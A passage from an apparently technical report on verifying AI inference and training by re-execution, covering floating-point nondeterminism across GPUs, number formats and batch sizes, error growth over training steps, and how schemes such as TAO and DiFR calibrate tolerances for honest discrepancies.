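| Number format | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

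Batch size, here the number of Monte Carlo samples (random draws) that the model processes at once, had by far the largest effect. Changing it may alter the draws themselves as well as the rounding, so the measured effect probably overstates the effect of rounding. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the standard deviation was 2.2 points across GPU types and 0.6 points across number formats.

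### Cankaya's ranking

Cankaya gives a ranking of the factors for ordinary language models. From the largest effect to the smallest, it runs:

1. quantization and number format
2. the attention implementation, such as eager or FlashAttention
3. the accelerator model
4. the remaining factors, including batch size, tensor parallelism, and whether the computation ran as prefill or decode

He calls this a rough hierarchy, and he noticed it partly while developing his emulator, a program that reproduces a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. Whenever the results differed from the GPU's, he looked for an operation the emulator modelled wrongly, corrected it and checked how much error remained.

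This gave him an unusually direct view of where rounding differences come from. But his ranking doesn't give the sizes of the effects, so we can't tell whether the accelerator model matters twice as much as the batch size or twenty times as much. He also doesn't say which settings he averaged over. The ranking compares the effects of changing one factor at a time and doesn't measure each factor's share of the variance.

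Some of his other measurements support listing the attention implementation above the accelerator model, because it changed his results far more than the GPU did. Library versions are not on the list, although his comparison of CUDA 11.8 with 12.1 shows that an update can matter.

Batch size's low rank in Cankaya's results fits poorly with those of Yuan and colleagues, where batch size alone produced almost as much spread as GPU type and count together. Prompt length may explain the difference, because Cankaya mostly used prompts long enough that batch size no longer affected prefill, while the mathematics problems used by Yuan and colleagues are much shorter. The studies also used different measures, with Cankaya comparing log-probabilities and internal vectors and Yuan and colleagues comparing the top token's probability. For a verifier whose customers mostly send short prompts, batch size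 may not be the least important factor.

Quantization comes first because it changes the weights themselves. If one run uses 4-bit weights and the other BF16 weights, their results would differ even with exact arithmetic. Number format matters for a different reason in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues.

### How errors combine

In his paper, Cankaya writes that rounding differences from separate factors are approximately additive. In an earlier post, *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI governance*, he reports that differences between GPU types mask the effects of batch size and tensor parallelism. A verifier could detect a changed batch size by re-executing on the same type of GPU, but not on another type. These two statements seem to conflict, because if the effects add up, it is not obvious why the smaller one should disappear.

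The answer depends on what "add" means for a list of numbers. Let $e_1$ be the change in the hidden states caused by one factor and $e_2$ the change caused by another. If the changes simply add, the squared length of the total is

$$\lVert e_1 + e_2 \rVert^2 = \lVert e_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert e_2 \rVert^2 + 2\, e_1 \cdot e_2$$

If the two errors are independent, their product $e_1 \cdot e_2$ contains about as many positive terms as negative ones and is close to zero for a long list. The squares of the distances then add up, not the distances themselves. An error of 3% from the GPU type and an independent error of 1% from the batch size combine to

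$$\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2} \approx 3.2$$

percent. They would combine to 4% only if both errors pushed every number in the same direction, and to 2% if they pushed in opposite directions.

The two statements are compatible because the 1% error adds in full to the larger error in the hidden states but increases the measured distance by only about a twentieth. To notice it, a verifier would need to know very precisely how far apart the hidden states from the two types of GPU normally are.

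We can estimate how large an effect could stay hidden. When Cankaya switched off the Marlin kernel and also changed the GPU, he measured 0.99 and 0.95 times the distance from changing the GPU alone. Independent errors cannot make the distance shorter on average, so ratios below 1 suggest that these measurements scatter by about 5%. An independent effect that raises the distance by 5% has a size of

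$$\sqrt{1.05^2 - 1} \approx 0.32$$

times the effect of the GPU. A factor with almost a third of the effect of changing the GPU could therefore pass unnoticed.

Masking could also occur if every setup has its own unrelated rounding errors. Suppose the provider uses GPU A and the verifier uses GPU B. If the provider changes its batch size, its rounding errors change, but its result stays equally far from the verifier's, even if batch size matters as much as GPU type. So a factor may have a large effect even if that effect disappears when the GPU types differ.

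A verifier can tell these explanations apart by changing the batch size on one GPU and comparing the resulting distance with the distance between two types of GPU. The first distance should be much smaller if batch size is a small independent effect, but similar to the second if changing the batch size replaces all the rounding errors. Yuan and colleagues' results on short problems are closer to the latter prediction.

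The emulator results suggest the opposite, because each correction consistently reduced the remaining error. That would not happen if a single mismatch were enough to replace all the rounding errors. However, Cankaya mostly tested single attention or feed-forward blocks. Errors may add up within one block, but after dozens of layers even a small initial difference may have changed the rounding almost everywhere. Tests at several depths of the same model could show whether this happens.

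### The ranking depends on the measure

A small difference in hidden states can leave the text unchanged or make it diverge. Results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the medium LiveCodeBench problems show how much the choice of measure matters. Each row gives the spread across setups within one number format.

| Measure | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the top token's probability | 0.52 points | 0.09 points | near zero |
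| Average position of the first different token | 44 | 268 | 2,292 |
| Problems on which answers diverged | 100% | 100% | 19.9% |
| Standard deviation of answer length | 8,893 tokens | 8,027 tokens | 548 tokens |
| Standard deviation of accuracy | 2.28 points | 2.21 points | 0.44 points |

Switching from BF16 to FP16 reduces the spread of probabilities about sixfold but hardly changes the spread of accuracy or answer length. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, so even the smaller errors in FP16 eventually change a token. After that, the remaining text differs as much as it does in BF16. A verifier who looked only at finished answers might conclude that FP16 was no better.

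Changing the model affects the variation in answer length far more than the variation in token probabilities. On the same problems in BF16, probabilities varied only about a third more for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B than for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the standard deviation of answer length was 8,893 tokens for R1-Distill and 26 for Qwen2.5. This fits Fu and colleagues' argument that differences in final performance come from the length of the answers and the number of tokens whose top candidates are nearly tied. They suggest that one could estimate the effect on the text from the token probabilities of a single run, instead of repeating the run many times.

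Which of two GPU types shows more variation can depend on whether it is measured in token probabilities or in accuracy. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME, the top token's probability varied slightly more on A100s than on L40S GPUs, but the standard deviation of accuracy was 5.4 points on A100s and 11.8 on L40S GPUs. With only 30 problems, a few chance changes of answer can produce such a reversal. Yuan and colleagues found no clear pattern in accuracy when they compared factors, and recommend comparing them by the probabilities instead.

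Random sampling makes the effects of these factors even harder to see. The same team sampled 64 answers to each of 30 AIME problems and averaged their accuracy. Across six setups, the standard deviation for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was 0.37 points in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32, although results usually vary less in FP32. With this many answers, random sampling alone can produce a standard deviation of up to about 1.1 points, so the difference between the formats is probably due to chance.

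*The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) shows a similar contrast for inference engines. It compares five engines with the Transformers library and records the first token at which their answers differ. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Llama 3.1 8B in the engine Ollama diverged as early as the 12th token. Yet until the answers diverged, the five most likely tokens were mostly the same in both runs. The paper measures this overlap with the Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists differ by one token, the similarity is 4/6, or 67%. This measure ignores order, so two tokens can swap places and change the answer while the similarity stays at 100%.

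Versions of a model can get the same test score while giving different answers. Fang and colleagues show three multiple-choice questions that LLaDA answered wrongly in INT8 (an 8-bit integer format), BF16 and FP16. On each question, the BF16 and FP16 versions gave the same wrong answer and the INT8 version gave a different one. All three versions scored zero on these questions, so comparing their accuracy would show no effect of number format, but a verifier comparing individual answers would find that INT8 differed from the other two every time.

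A verifier should rank the factors with the measure it will use to check the provider. If it compares hidden states under teacher forcing, rankings based on benchmark accuracy are of little use.

### What the specification already fixes

Once the specification fixes a factor, that factor no longer contributes to the differences between honest re-runs. Karvonen and colleagues' specification fixes the weights and the numerical precision, which removes the first item on Cankaya's list. The attention implementation then becomes the largest factor, unless the specification fixes that too.

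Suppose the attention implementation causes a 10% error, the GPU type a 3% error and the batch size a 1% error, and the errors are independent. These numbers are invented, but the ranking of the factors is Cankaya's.

| What the specification fixes | Remaining discrepancy |
|---|---|
| Weights and number format | 10.5% |
| Weights, number format and batch size | 10.4% |
| Weights, number format and attention implementation | 3.2% |
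| Weights, number format, attention implementation and GPU type | 1% |
| All of these and batch size | 0 |

Fixing the batch size reduces the discrepancy very little while the other factors still vary, but it removes all of the remaining discrepancy once they are fixed. A verifier who wants a narrower tolerance should therefore start with the largest factor, while one who wants exact matches has to fix them all. According to Cankaya, if no kernel uses floating-point atomics, exact matches require fixing the weights, the accelerator model, the software versions and any custom kernels, the parallel layout for prefill and for decode, and the batch size at every step.

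The verifier's method can add to the discrepancy, because a verifier who checks generated text with prefill compares its prefill results with the provider's decode results. Cankaya ranks this difference among the smallest factors. It would matter little if the verifier used a different type of GPU from the provider, but it could prevent an exact match if both used the same type.

If a specification requires batch-invariant kernels, batch size has no effect and GPU type may become the largest remaining factor. Cooper and colleagues point out that Thinking Machines' batch-invariant kernels still give results that depend on the GPU's architecture. Their system, ReproFuse, removes this dependence for the operations that take up most of the computation. It uses only standard fused multiply-add instructions, which multiply two numbers, add a third and round once by the same rule on every GPU. A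 specification built on such kernels could permit several types of GPU without increasing the differences these operations cause between honest re-runs.

A verifier could directly measure how much of the variance each factor accounts for under a specification that permits several setups. For example, four types of GPU, three attention implementations, three batch sizes and two parallel layouts make 72 combinations. The verifier would run the same tokens through all 72 and compare the hidden states. If each setup gives identical results every time, one run per combination is enough for each input. The comparison would show, for that model, the effect of changing each factor alone, each factor's share of the variance, how the factors interact, and which restriction reduces the spread most.

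## Re-executing training steps

A verifier can check training by re-running it from the provider's saved weights and comparing the result with the next saved copy. Each training step begins with a forward pass, so everything that makes honest forward passes differ applies here too, and the rest of the step adds more sources of difference.

### What a training step adds to a forward pass

A training step has three parts. The forward pass computes the model's outputs on a batch of examples and a loss, which measures how wrong they are. The backward pass works back through the layers to find the gradient, which shows how the loss would change with each weight. An optimizer then adjusts the weights. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, computes

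$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, g_t$$

where $W_t$ are the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

The backward pass adds up different things from the forward pass. If a layer multiplies its inputs $X$ by weights $W$ to produce $Y$, the gradient of the loss $L$ for those weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = X^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial Y}$$

Each row of $X$ belongs to one token, so each entry of this product is a sum over every token in the batch, which can have millions of terms. The sums in the forward pass have as many terms as the layer is wide, typically a few thousand.

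In attention, the gradient for a token's query (the vector compared with the keys of earlier tokens) is a sum over those earlier tokens. A fast backward kernel gives each block of threads a group of earlier tokens, so that the block can finish those tokens' own gradients alone. This splits each query's gradient across several blocks. The attention library FlashAttention-3 combines the parts with atomic addition by default, so the order of addition can vary and two runs on one GPU can differ. To keep the order fixed, the blocks must wait for each other or use extra memory.

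Making training deterministic slows it by widely varying amounts. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) reports a slowdown of about 15% for cuDNN. Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained a small graph network in 0.18 seconds with nondeterministic atomic addition and 0.48 seconds without it. *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports overheads of up to 746%, depending on the model and the GPU.

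Training also adds gradients across GPUs. With data parallelism, each of $G$ GPUs computes the gradient for its share $B_r$ of a batch of $B$ examples, and AllReduce adds the shares:

$$g = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{r=1}^{G} \sum_{i \in B_r} g_i$$

During inference, extra copies of the model only change the batch size. During training they regroup a sum that affects every weight.

The optimizer can enlarge a rounding difference. Adam, which is common in language-model training, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. At the first step, this moves almost every weight by about the learning rate $\eta$, however small its gradient. If rounding makes a weight's gradient 0.000001 in one run and −0.000001 in another, the updated weights differ by $0.000002\,\eta$ under plain gradient descent but by nearly $2\eta$ under Adam,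 about a million times as much.

Later steps are less sensitive to rounding differences because the optimizer's averages contain many earlier gradients. But to re-run one of these steps, a verifier needs the provider's averages as well as its weights. If the verifier started with empty averages, its first step would differ from the provider's by far more than rounding could explain.

### One step and many steps

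Suppose the provider saves its weights every $k$ steps. The verifier loads $W_t$, repeats the $k$ steps and arrives at $W'_{t+k}$. The discrepancy it sees is

$$\varepsilon_k(t) = \lVert W_{t+k} - W'_{t+k} \rVert$$

With $k = 1$, this comes from the rounding in a single step. With a larger $k$, every step after the first starts from weights that already differ. Let $\delta_j$ be the difference between the two sets of weights after $j$ steps, and $r_j$ the difference that rounding makes to the next gradient. For plain gradient descent, while $\delta_j$ is small,

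$$\delta_{j+1} \approx (I - \eta H_j)\,\delta_j - \eta\, r_j$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_j$ contains the second derivatives of the loss, which describe how its surface curves. In a direction with curvature $h$, each step multiplies the existing difference by $1 - \eta h$. The difference shrinks where the surface curves gently upwards, like the inside of a bowl. It grows where the surface curves downwards, or upwards so sharply that each step overshoots the bottom and lands further up the other side.

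The table shows how much this matters if rounding adds one unit of difference at every step. The new errors all point in the same direction in every row except the second.

| Effect of each step on the existing difference | After 1 step | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks it by 10% | 1 | 6.5 | 10 |
| Leaves it alone, new errors point in random directions | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Leaves it alone | 1 | 10 | 100 |
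| Enlarges it by 5% | 1 | 12.6 | 2,610 |

All four cases look the same after one step, so a verifier can't estimate the spread after 100 steps by scaling up the spread after one. It has to measure the spread at the interval the provider uses, and the agreed specification should set that interval.

It's also better to divide the discrepancy by the distance the weights moved than by their norm. Suppose the weights have a norm of 100, one step moves them by 0.01, and two honest runs of that step end up 0.0001 apart. A provider who skipped the step and returned the old weights would be off by 0.01, which is only 0.01% of the norm and looks harmless. Dividing by the distance moved makes that error 100%, compared with 1% for the honest discrepancy.

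### Measurements from proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues measured this discrepancy in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) for a scheme in which a trainer proves that it trained a model. The trainer saves the model's weights every $k$ steps and records which examples it used, and a verifier re-executes some of the intervals between saves. The team tested two image classifiers, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, datasets with 50,000 small training images each. Each model trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data) of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps in total. The paper doesn't name the GPUs.

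Jia and colleagues divided the largest error at any point in the run by the distance between two models trained from different starting weights and with the data in a different order. For ResNet-20 this reference distance was 71.4. A result of 1 means the re-run was as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. The table gives the results for ResNet-20.

| Distance measure | One step | Full run | Full run, deterministic operations |
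|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (sum of absolute differences) | 0.001 | 0.974 | 0.582 |
| L2 | 0.001 | 0.955 | 0.569 |
| Largest single difference | 0.001 | 0.769 | 0.307 |
| Cosine distance (difference in direction) | 0.000 | 0.914 | 0.460 |

Honest re-runs differed after one step by about a thousandth of the distance between unrelated models. After a full run from the same starting weights on the same data, they differed by almost that whole distance, so no tolerance could separate an honest re-run from a different model.

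The provider doesn't have to save its weights after every step to avoid this. When the team saved them once per epoch, the error for ResNet-20 stayed below the 0.569 of the deterministic full run. That requires 200 saved copies instead of 78,000, and many trainers save once per epoch anyway. Over 12 steps, the learning rate had little effect on the error unless it was as high as 1, where the error rose sharply, perhaps because such large steps overshoot.

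Deterministic operations roughly halved the error for ResNet-20 but didn't reduce it for ResNet-50. If every operation had repeated exactly on the same setup, the error would have been zero. Jia and colleagues suspect that PyTorch's settings missed the main source of randomness in ResNet-50. They also report that deterministic operations lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, although a different order of addition shouldn't make a model consistently worse. Zhuang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using a V100, and accuracy averaged 93.44% with deterministic software and 93.32% without it. The deterministic runs of Jia and colleagues may have differed from their other runs in something besides rounding.

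The team suggests storing checkpoints in FP16 to save space, so the verifier starts from slightly different weights than the provider did. They say this adds minimal error, and a rough estimate is consistent with this. If the two reference models had weights of equal norm, the distances between them imply a norm of about 55. Rounding to FP16 would then move the weights by about 0.00015 of the reference distance, well below the one-step error of 0.001. BF16 would move them eight times as far, about as much as the one-step error.

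### Does the error grow linearly?

Jia and colleagues attribute the large error over a full run to a "linear increase in entropy". They model rounding as random noise that is independent from step to step and always has the same distribution. Under this assumption, they prove that the entropy of the sequence of weights grows linearly, but not that the distance between the weights grows in proportion to the number of steps.

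Entropy describes how many sequences are possible, not how far apart their final weights are. If rounding could send each step one of two ways with equal probability, $T$ steps would allow $2^T$ sequences and the entropy would be $T$ bits. The entropy would be the same whether the final weights were a billionth apart or as far apart as those of unrelated models. If two setups each repeat exactly, each has one possible sequence and zero entropy, but the weights from one can still diverge from the weights from the other.

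The measurements don't fit linear growth either. An error of 0.001 per step would add up to 78 over 78,000 steps, but the measured error was 0.955. The uncertainty in the one-step figure is as large as the figure itself, but even 0.0001 per step would add up to 7.8. Independent errors in random directions would give only about 0.28, so training probably amplified the differences for a time. The growth then has to level off, because two runs can hardly end up further apart than two unrelated models.

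Summers and Dinneen observed the early growth more directly. They trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 twice, changing only one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that FP32 allows. The two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first epoch, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third. Linear growth would have given only 0.54 after the third. This was a single pair of runs, and the learning rate was still rising in those epochs, which would speed up the separation. Accuracy is also only an indirect measure of the distance between weights.

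The amplification depends on the model. When Summers and Dinneen made the same one-bit change to a linear model, the weights stayed extremely close throughout training and no test prediction changed. A linear model's loss is convex, so small enough training steps never enlarge a difference. Adding one hidden layer made the spread of the final loss about 10,000 times as large.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) repeated some of this work with 4,000 runs per condition. In short training runs, a slight change to one starting weight caused two models to disagree on 7.0% to 7.5% of their predictions. Changes made later in training had less effect.

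The same paper compared three sources of randomness: the starting weights, the order of the data and the random alterations to the images. After one epoch, varying only one of them produced 25% to 40% less variance in accuracy than varying all three. After full training, varying one produced as much variance as varying all three. The size of the original disturbance therefore matters only in short runs, so a verifier who wants to tell a small rounding error from a larger deviation needs to re-execute a short interval.

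### Identical training on different GPU types

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) compared three NVIDIA GPUs from different generations: the Titan XP, the RTX 2080 Ti and the A40. They trained ResNet-50 from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and fine-tuned GPT-2 (117 million parameters) on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. All runs used the same software versions, random seeds and deterministic settings.

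Repeated runs on one type of GPU gave identical results, which contradicts the conclusion of Jia and colleagues that a verifier cannot reproduce an entire training run. Between runs on different types of GPU, the weights moved further apart during training. Srivastava and colleagues plot this as a curve and describe it only as an increasing divergence, which could mean slow or fast growth.

Across ten pairs of models, changing the GPU type moved the weights by an average distance of 1.1, while changing the order of the data moved them by 133.2. The average distances between the models' outputs were 0.26 and 5.3, respectively. Rounding differences between GPUs thus had less than 1% of the effect of data order on the weights and about 5% on the outputs.

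This is far from the 95.5% that Jia and colleagues found. The length of training might explain the hundredfold gap. Fine-tuning GPT-2 took only about 2,150 steps and started from an already trained model, so if the 1.1 comes from GPT-2, the differences may not have had time to grow. Jia and colleagues' reference models also had different starting weights, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

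The GPU types also differed in how they generated random numbers, which is unrelated to rounding. Many models use dropout during training, which sets randomly chosen values to zero. Srivastava and colleagues found that PyTorch's random number generator gave identical results on five GPU types only up to 40,960 numbers at a time. At 40,961, one type produced different numbers from the same seed, and at 69,633 the RTX 2080 Ti did too. One layer of GPT-2 in their experiment produced about 393,000 values per batch, so two honest parties with the same seed would have zeroed different ones. The team solved this by generating the random numbers in smaller pieces. If the verifier overlooked this kind of mismatch, it would inflate the honest spread, as a bug in an inference engine would.

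To get identical weights on different GPUs, the team computed in FP64 and rounded to FP32 after each layer. This removes nearly all the differences. The rest occur when two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary, so the trainer records which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor, who verifies the training, rounds them the same way. With this method, the weights matched exactly for every pair of GPUs tested.

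The auditor needed few corrections. For ResNet-50, it made about 25 per training step, while the size of the logs implies about 456 million rounded values per step. Without those corrections, the differences in the last digit were still enough to make the two runs' weights diverge, which is further evidence that training amplifies such differences.

In the team's tests, the auditor needed no corrections when rounding dropped five more binary digits. Each dropped digit halves the number of rounding boundaries, so two nearly equal results are less likely to have one between them.

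Rounding and logging made each step take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The compressed logs for ResNet-50 were 96 MB per step, so the full run of 78,200 steps would need about 7.5 TB.

### Rounding compared with random seeds

Two ordinary training runs also differ because they start from different random weights and see the data in a different order. *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) separates this from what it calls implementation-level variance, which comes from parallelism, software optimizations and floating-point arithmetic. Researchers can measure implementation-level variance by fixing every random seed and repeating the training. The paper's experiments covered three datasets and six networks.

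In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) trained image classifiers repeatedly and found that the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.02 with fixed seeds and 0.027 with different seeds. They conclude that GPU nondeterminism accounts for nearly 74% of the standard deviation. But standard deviations of independent effects don't add, and as a share of the variance the figure is about 55%. Even this share is meaningful only if the variances from different sources add.

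Summers and Dinneen's results suggest that they don't. They trained their 14-layer ResNet for 500 epochs on two V100s, 100 times for each source of variation. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy and the average share of test images on which two models disagreed.

| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
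| Order of the data | 0.25 points | 10.6% |
| Random alterations to the images | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| cuDNN's nondeterminism | 0.22 points | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 points | 10.7% |
| Last bit of one starting weight | 0.21 points | 10.6% |

If the four sources had contributed independently, their combined standard deviation would have been about 0.47 points. It was 0.26, hardly more than that of any one source alone. In one test, cuDNN's nondeterminism changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%, yet over 500 epochs it had almost the same effect as completely different starting weights.

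The pattern held in a small language model, where a one-bit change caused 17.7% disagreement and all sources together caused 17.4%. It also held for 20 runs of ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, where the figures were 20.6% and 20.7%. It did not hold on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, where the one-bit change caused 0.30% disagreement and all sources together caused 0.56%.

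Differences that begin later in training have less time to grow, but the final spread falls only slowly as their start is delayed. When Summers and Dinneen kept training identical for the first 50 epochs and then let it vary, the final spread was nearly as large as when training varied from the start. In *MoE Pretraining*, early changes of parallel layout also mattered more than late ones.

Zhuang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on P100, V100, RTX5000 and T4 GPUs and on Google's TPUs. They varied the seeds, the tooling (their word for hardware and software together) or both. They ran each condition ten times, or five times for ImageNet. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy on the V100, in percentage points.

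| Model and dataset | Both vary | Only seeds vary | Only tooling varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A standard deviation from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so we can't tell from this table whether seeds or tooling cause more variation. The team's other measures were clearer. Tooling alone led to less disagreement between models and smaller distances between their weights than seeds did, although both effects were substantial.

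This differs somewhat from Summers and Dinneen, who found almost no gap between the sources. The gap in weights may simply arise because runs with different seeds start far apart, whereas runs that differ only in tooling start from the same point. That doesn't explain the gap in predictions, which might depend on the length of training or the type of model. Zhuang and colleagues found, for example, that the spread depends on whether a network uses batch normalization, which rescales the numbers inside it using averages over the batch.

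### Why equal accuracy can hide different weights

Summers and Dinneen's model got about 1,000 of 10,000 test images wrong. When only cuDNN's rounding varied, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points, or 22 images, but pairs of models disagreed on about 1,050 images on average. The models made roughly the same number of mistakes, but on partly different images. Accuracy depends only on the number of mistakes, so two models with 1,000 mistakes each could disagree on anywhere from 0 to 2,000 images.

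The weights can differ even when all the predictions agree. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the network's list of weights but not the function it computes. Zhuang and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that two runs would differ by exactly such a swap, but a large network has many distinct sets of weights that do a task about equally well, and training can reach any of them.

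Accuracy can converge while the models remain different. In the one-bit experiment, the accuracy gap between the two models shrank from 10.42 points after three epochs to 0.12 points at the end of training (90.12% and 90.0%). A verifier who retrains a model and gets the same accuracy has therefore confirmed that the recipe works, but would have to compare weights over short intervals to find out whether the provider followed it.

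### From small models to large ones

GPT-2 is the largest model that Jia, Srivastava, Zhuang, Summers and their colleagues used in their experiments. Today's largest language models have more than a thousand times as many parameters and train on thousands of GPUs, mostly in 16-bit or smaller formats. The small-model results show that differences can grow quickly but stay small over short intervals. They don't provide a tolerance for one training step of a frontier model.

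These teams also did not measure how far two parallel layouts differ after a single step, a comparison that a verifier of large-scale training would need. *MoE Pretraining* does compare layouts, but only after much of a training run, when differences have had time to grow.

It's unclear whether large models would show a larger discrepancy. Coarser number formats and longer gradient sums should increase it. The gradients of different tokens also partly cancel when the GPUs add them, so a small error in each can become a large share of the total. But independent rounding errors partly cancel too, and large models often train with low learning rates, which make each step's error smaller.

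A developer could settle much of this with a small experiment. Starting from checkpoints saved early, midway and late in a training run, it would repeat 1, 10 and 100 steps twice on the same machines, then on other machines of the same type, and then with each permitted parallel layout. For each comparison, it would divide the distance between the two sets of final weights by the distance the weights had moved from the checkpoint. In a training run of 500,000 steps, repeating 100 steps once would use 0.02% of the original computation. Developers already restart from checkpoints when hardware fails, so they have most of the tools they need.

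## How verification schemes have measured the honest spread

Researchers made most of the measurements above for other purposes, so a verifier can't simply take a tolerance directly from them. Three teams needed a tolerance for the schemes they were building to check other people's inference. The schemes are DiFR (Karvonen and colleagues), *TAO*, and *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). Each team ran models on several honest setups, recorded how far the results differed and chose a limit to match. The result of this calibration holds only for the kinds of setups and inputs the team used. To learn whether the limit works elsewhere, a team has to test it on an honest setup that it left out of the calibration.

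### Every operation on four GPUs

*TAO* ran two image models (ResNet-152 and Stable Diffusion) and two text models (BERT-large and Qwen3-8B) in FP32 on an RTX 4090, an RTX 6000, an A100 and an H100. PyTorch represents each model as a graph of 1,000 to 5,000 operations. *TAO* fixed the random seeds, switched off autotuning, turned on the libraries' deterministic modes and deliberately varied only the type of GPU.

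For operation $i$, GPUs $j$ and $k$ and input $s$, the team subtracted one output from the other, number by number:

$$e^{(i,j,k,s)} = \left|\, y_i^{(j,s)} - y_i^{(k,s)} \right|$$

The number of entries in an output depends on the length of the input text, so the team couldn't set a limit for each entry. Instead it recorded 22 percentiles of the differences, from the 1st to the 100th. Four GPUs make six pairs, so 50 inputs gave 300 comparisons per operation. For each percentile $p$, the team took the largest value from all the comparisons and multiplied it by 3:

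$$\tau_i(p) = 3 \,\max_{j,k,s}\; \mathrm{Percentile}_p\!\left(e^{(i,j,k,s)}\right)$$

For example, if the median difference in some matrix product never exceeded 0.000002, its limit would be 0.000006. The team set limits for relative differences the same way. Unlike the L2 distance, percentiles can distinguish one badly wrong number from small errors everywhere, because the first would break the limit for the 100th percentile and the second would break the limit for the median.

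The average differences were typically between 0.000001 and 0.00001. For the text models, measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst case that rounding theory allows, so a verifier relying on theory alone would have to accept much larger deviations.

*TAO* does not state whether both GPUs received identical inputs for each operation. Its formulas describe running the whole model on each GPU and comparing the outputs of every operation, so differences from earlier operations would carry over into later ones. But the average difference stayed flat from the first operations to the last, apart from local spikes, which is closer to what we would expect with identical inputs.

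If the limits include inherited differences, they suit the check that opens a dispute, which compares the final outputs of two complete runs. They would be looser than necessary for the check that closes it, where both sides have already agreed on the inputs to a single operation. The looser limits would protect honest providers but also let dishonest ones make somewhat larger changes without being caught.

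The team also tested whether 50 inputs were enough by tracking the running median of each operation's differences as it added inputs. For at least 90% of operations, this median moved by no more than about 5% over the last ten inputs, and leaving out any one input changed it by no more than 2%. Medians taken over a sliding window of ten inputs had a standard deviation of up to 11%.

These checks suggest that the median is stable, but the limits depend on the maximum, which can keep rising with more inputs long after the median has settled. If 51 inputs are all equally likely to produce the largest difference, the last one has a 1 in 51 chance, or about 2%, of exceeding the first 50. The factor of 3 is meant to allow for such cases, but the stability checks don't show whether it is too small or far larger than necessary.

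### No false alarms in 1,000 runs

The team then ran its whole procedure on 1,000 honest inputs and got no false alarms. If the runs were independent, the false-alarm rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, by the formula used earlier for repeated runs. A service checking 100,000 honest results a day could still have up to about 300 false alarms daily.

*TAO* reports no false alarms in these 1,000 runs, even with its tightest limits (apparently before multiplying by 3), but doesn't say which GPUs performed them. If the provider and verifier used the same type of GPU, the deterministic settings should have made their results identical, so a false alarm would have been impossible. If they used different types, the result is a little surprising. In the simple model above, the chance that none of 1,000 new inputs exceeds the largest of 50 earlier ones is 50 in 1,050, or about 5%. The chance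 rises to about 23% if we count all 300 comparisons as independent and assume that each new input involved only one pair of GPUs.

Either way, the evaluation used only the four GPU types from the calibration, so it did not test an unfamiliar one. The 0.3% applies to setups like those and is not evidence about a fifth type. The team acknowledges that new devices, kernels or library versions could fall outside the limits and cause disputes over honest results. It proposes approving families of setups in advance and updating the limits when honest results from a new setup exceed them.

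The team could have partly tested the limits with its existing data. It could have set them using the three pairs among three of the four GPUs, tested them on the three pairs that include the fourth, and repeated this with each GPU left out in turn.

### A score for sampled tokens

DiFR's main method compares the tokens that the provider sends to its customers with the verifier's own, so the provider doesn't have to record anything extra. Models usually pick tokens at random. vLLM and most other modern engines do this by adding noise to every token's score and picking the highest total. If the provider and verifier share a random seed, they add the same noise, so they can pick different tokens only if their scores differ.

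Suppose the temperature is 1 and two tokens are in contention:

| Token | Noise | Provider's score plus noise | Verifier's score plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "know" | 0.30 | 12.0625 + 0.30 = 12.3625 | 12.0000 + 0.30 = 12.3000 |
| "have" | 0.45 | 11.8750 + 0.45 = 12.3250 | 11.9375 + 0.45 = 12.3875 |

The scores differ by a single BF16 step, but the provider picks "know" and the verifier would have picked "have". Karvonen and colleagues measure how far the provider's token falls behind the verifier's choice, using the verifier's own numbers. Write $\ell_i$ for the verifier's score for token $i$, $g_i$ for the noise and $T$ for the temperature. If the provider chose $t^*$ and the verifier would have chosen $\hat t$, the gap is

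$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

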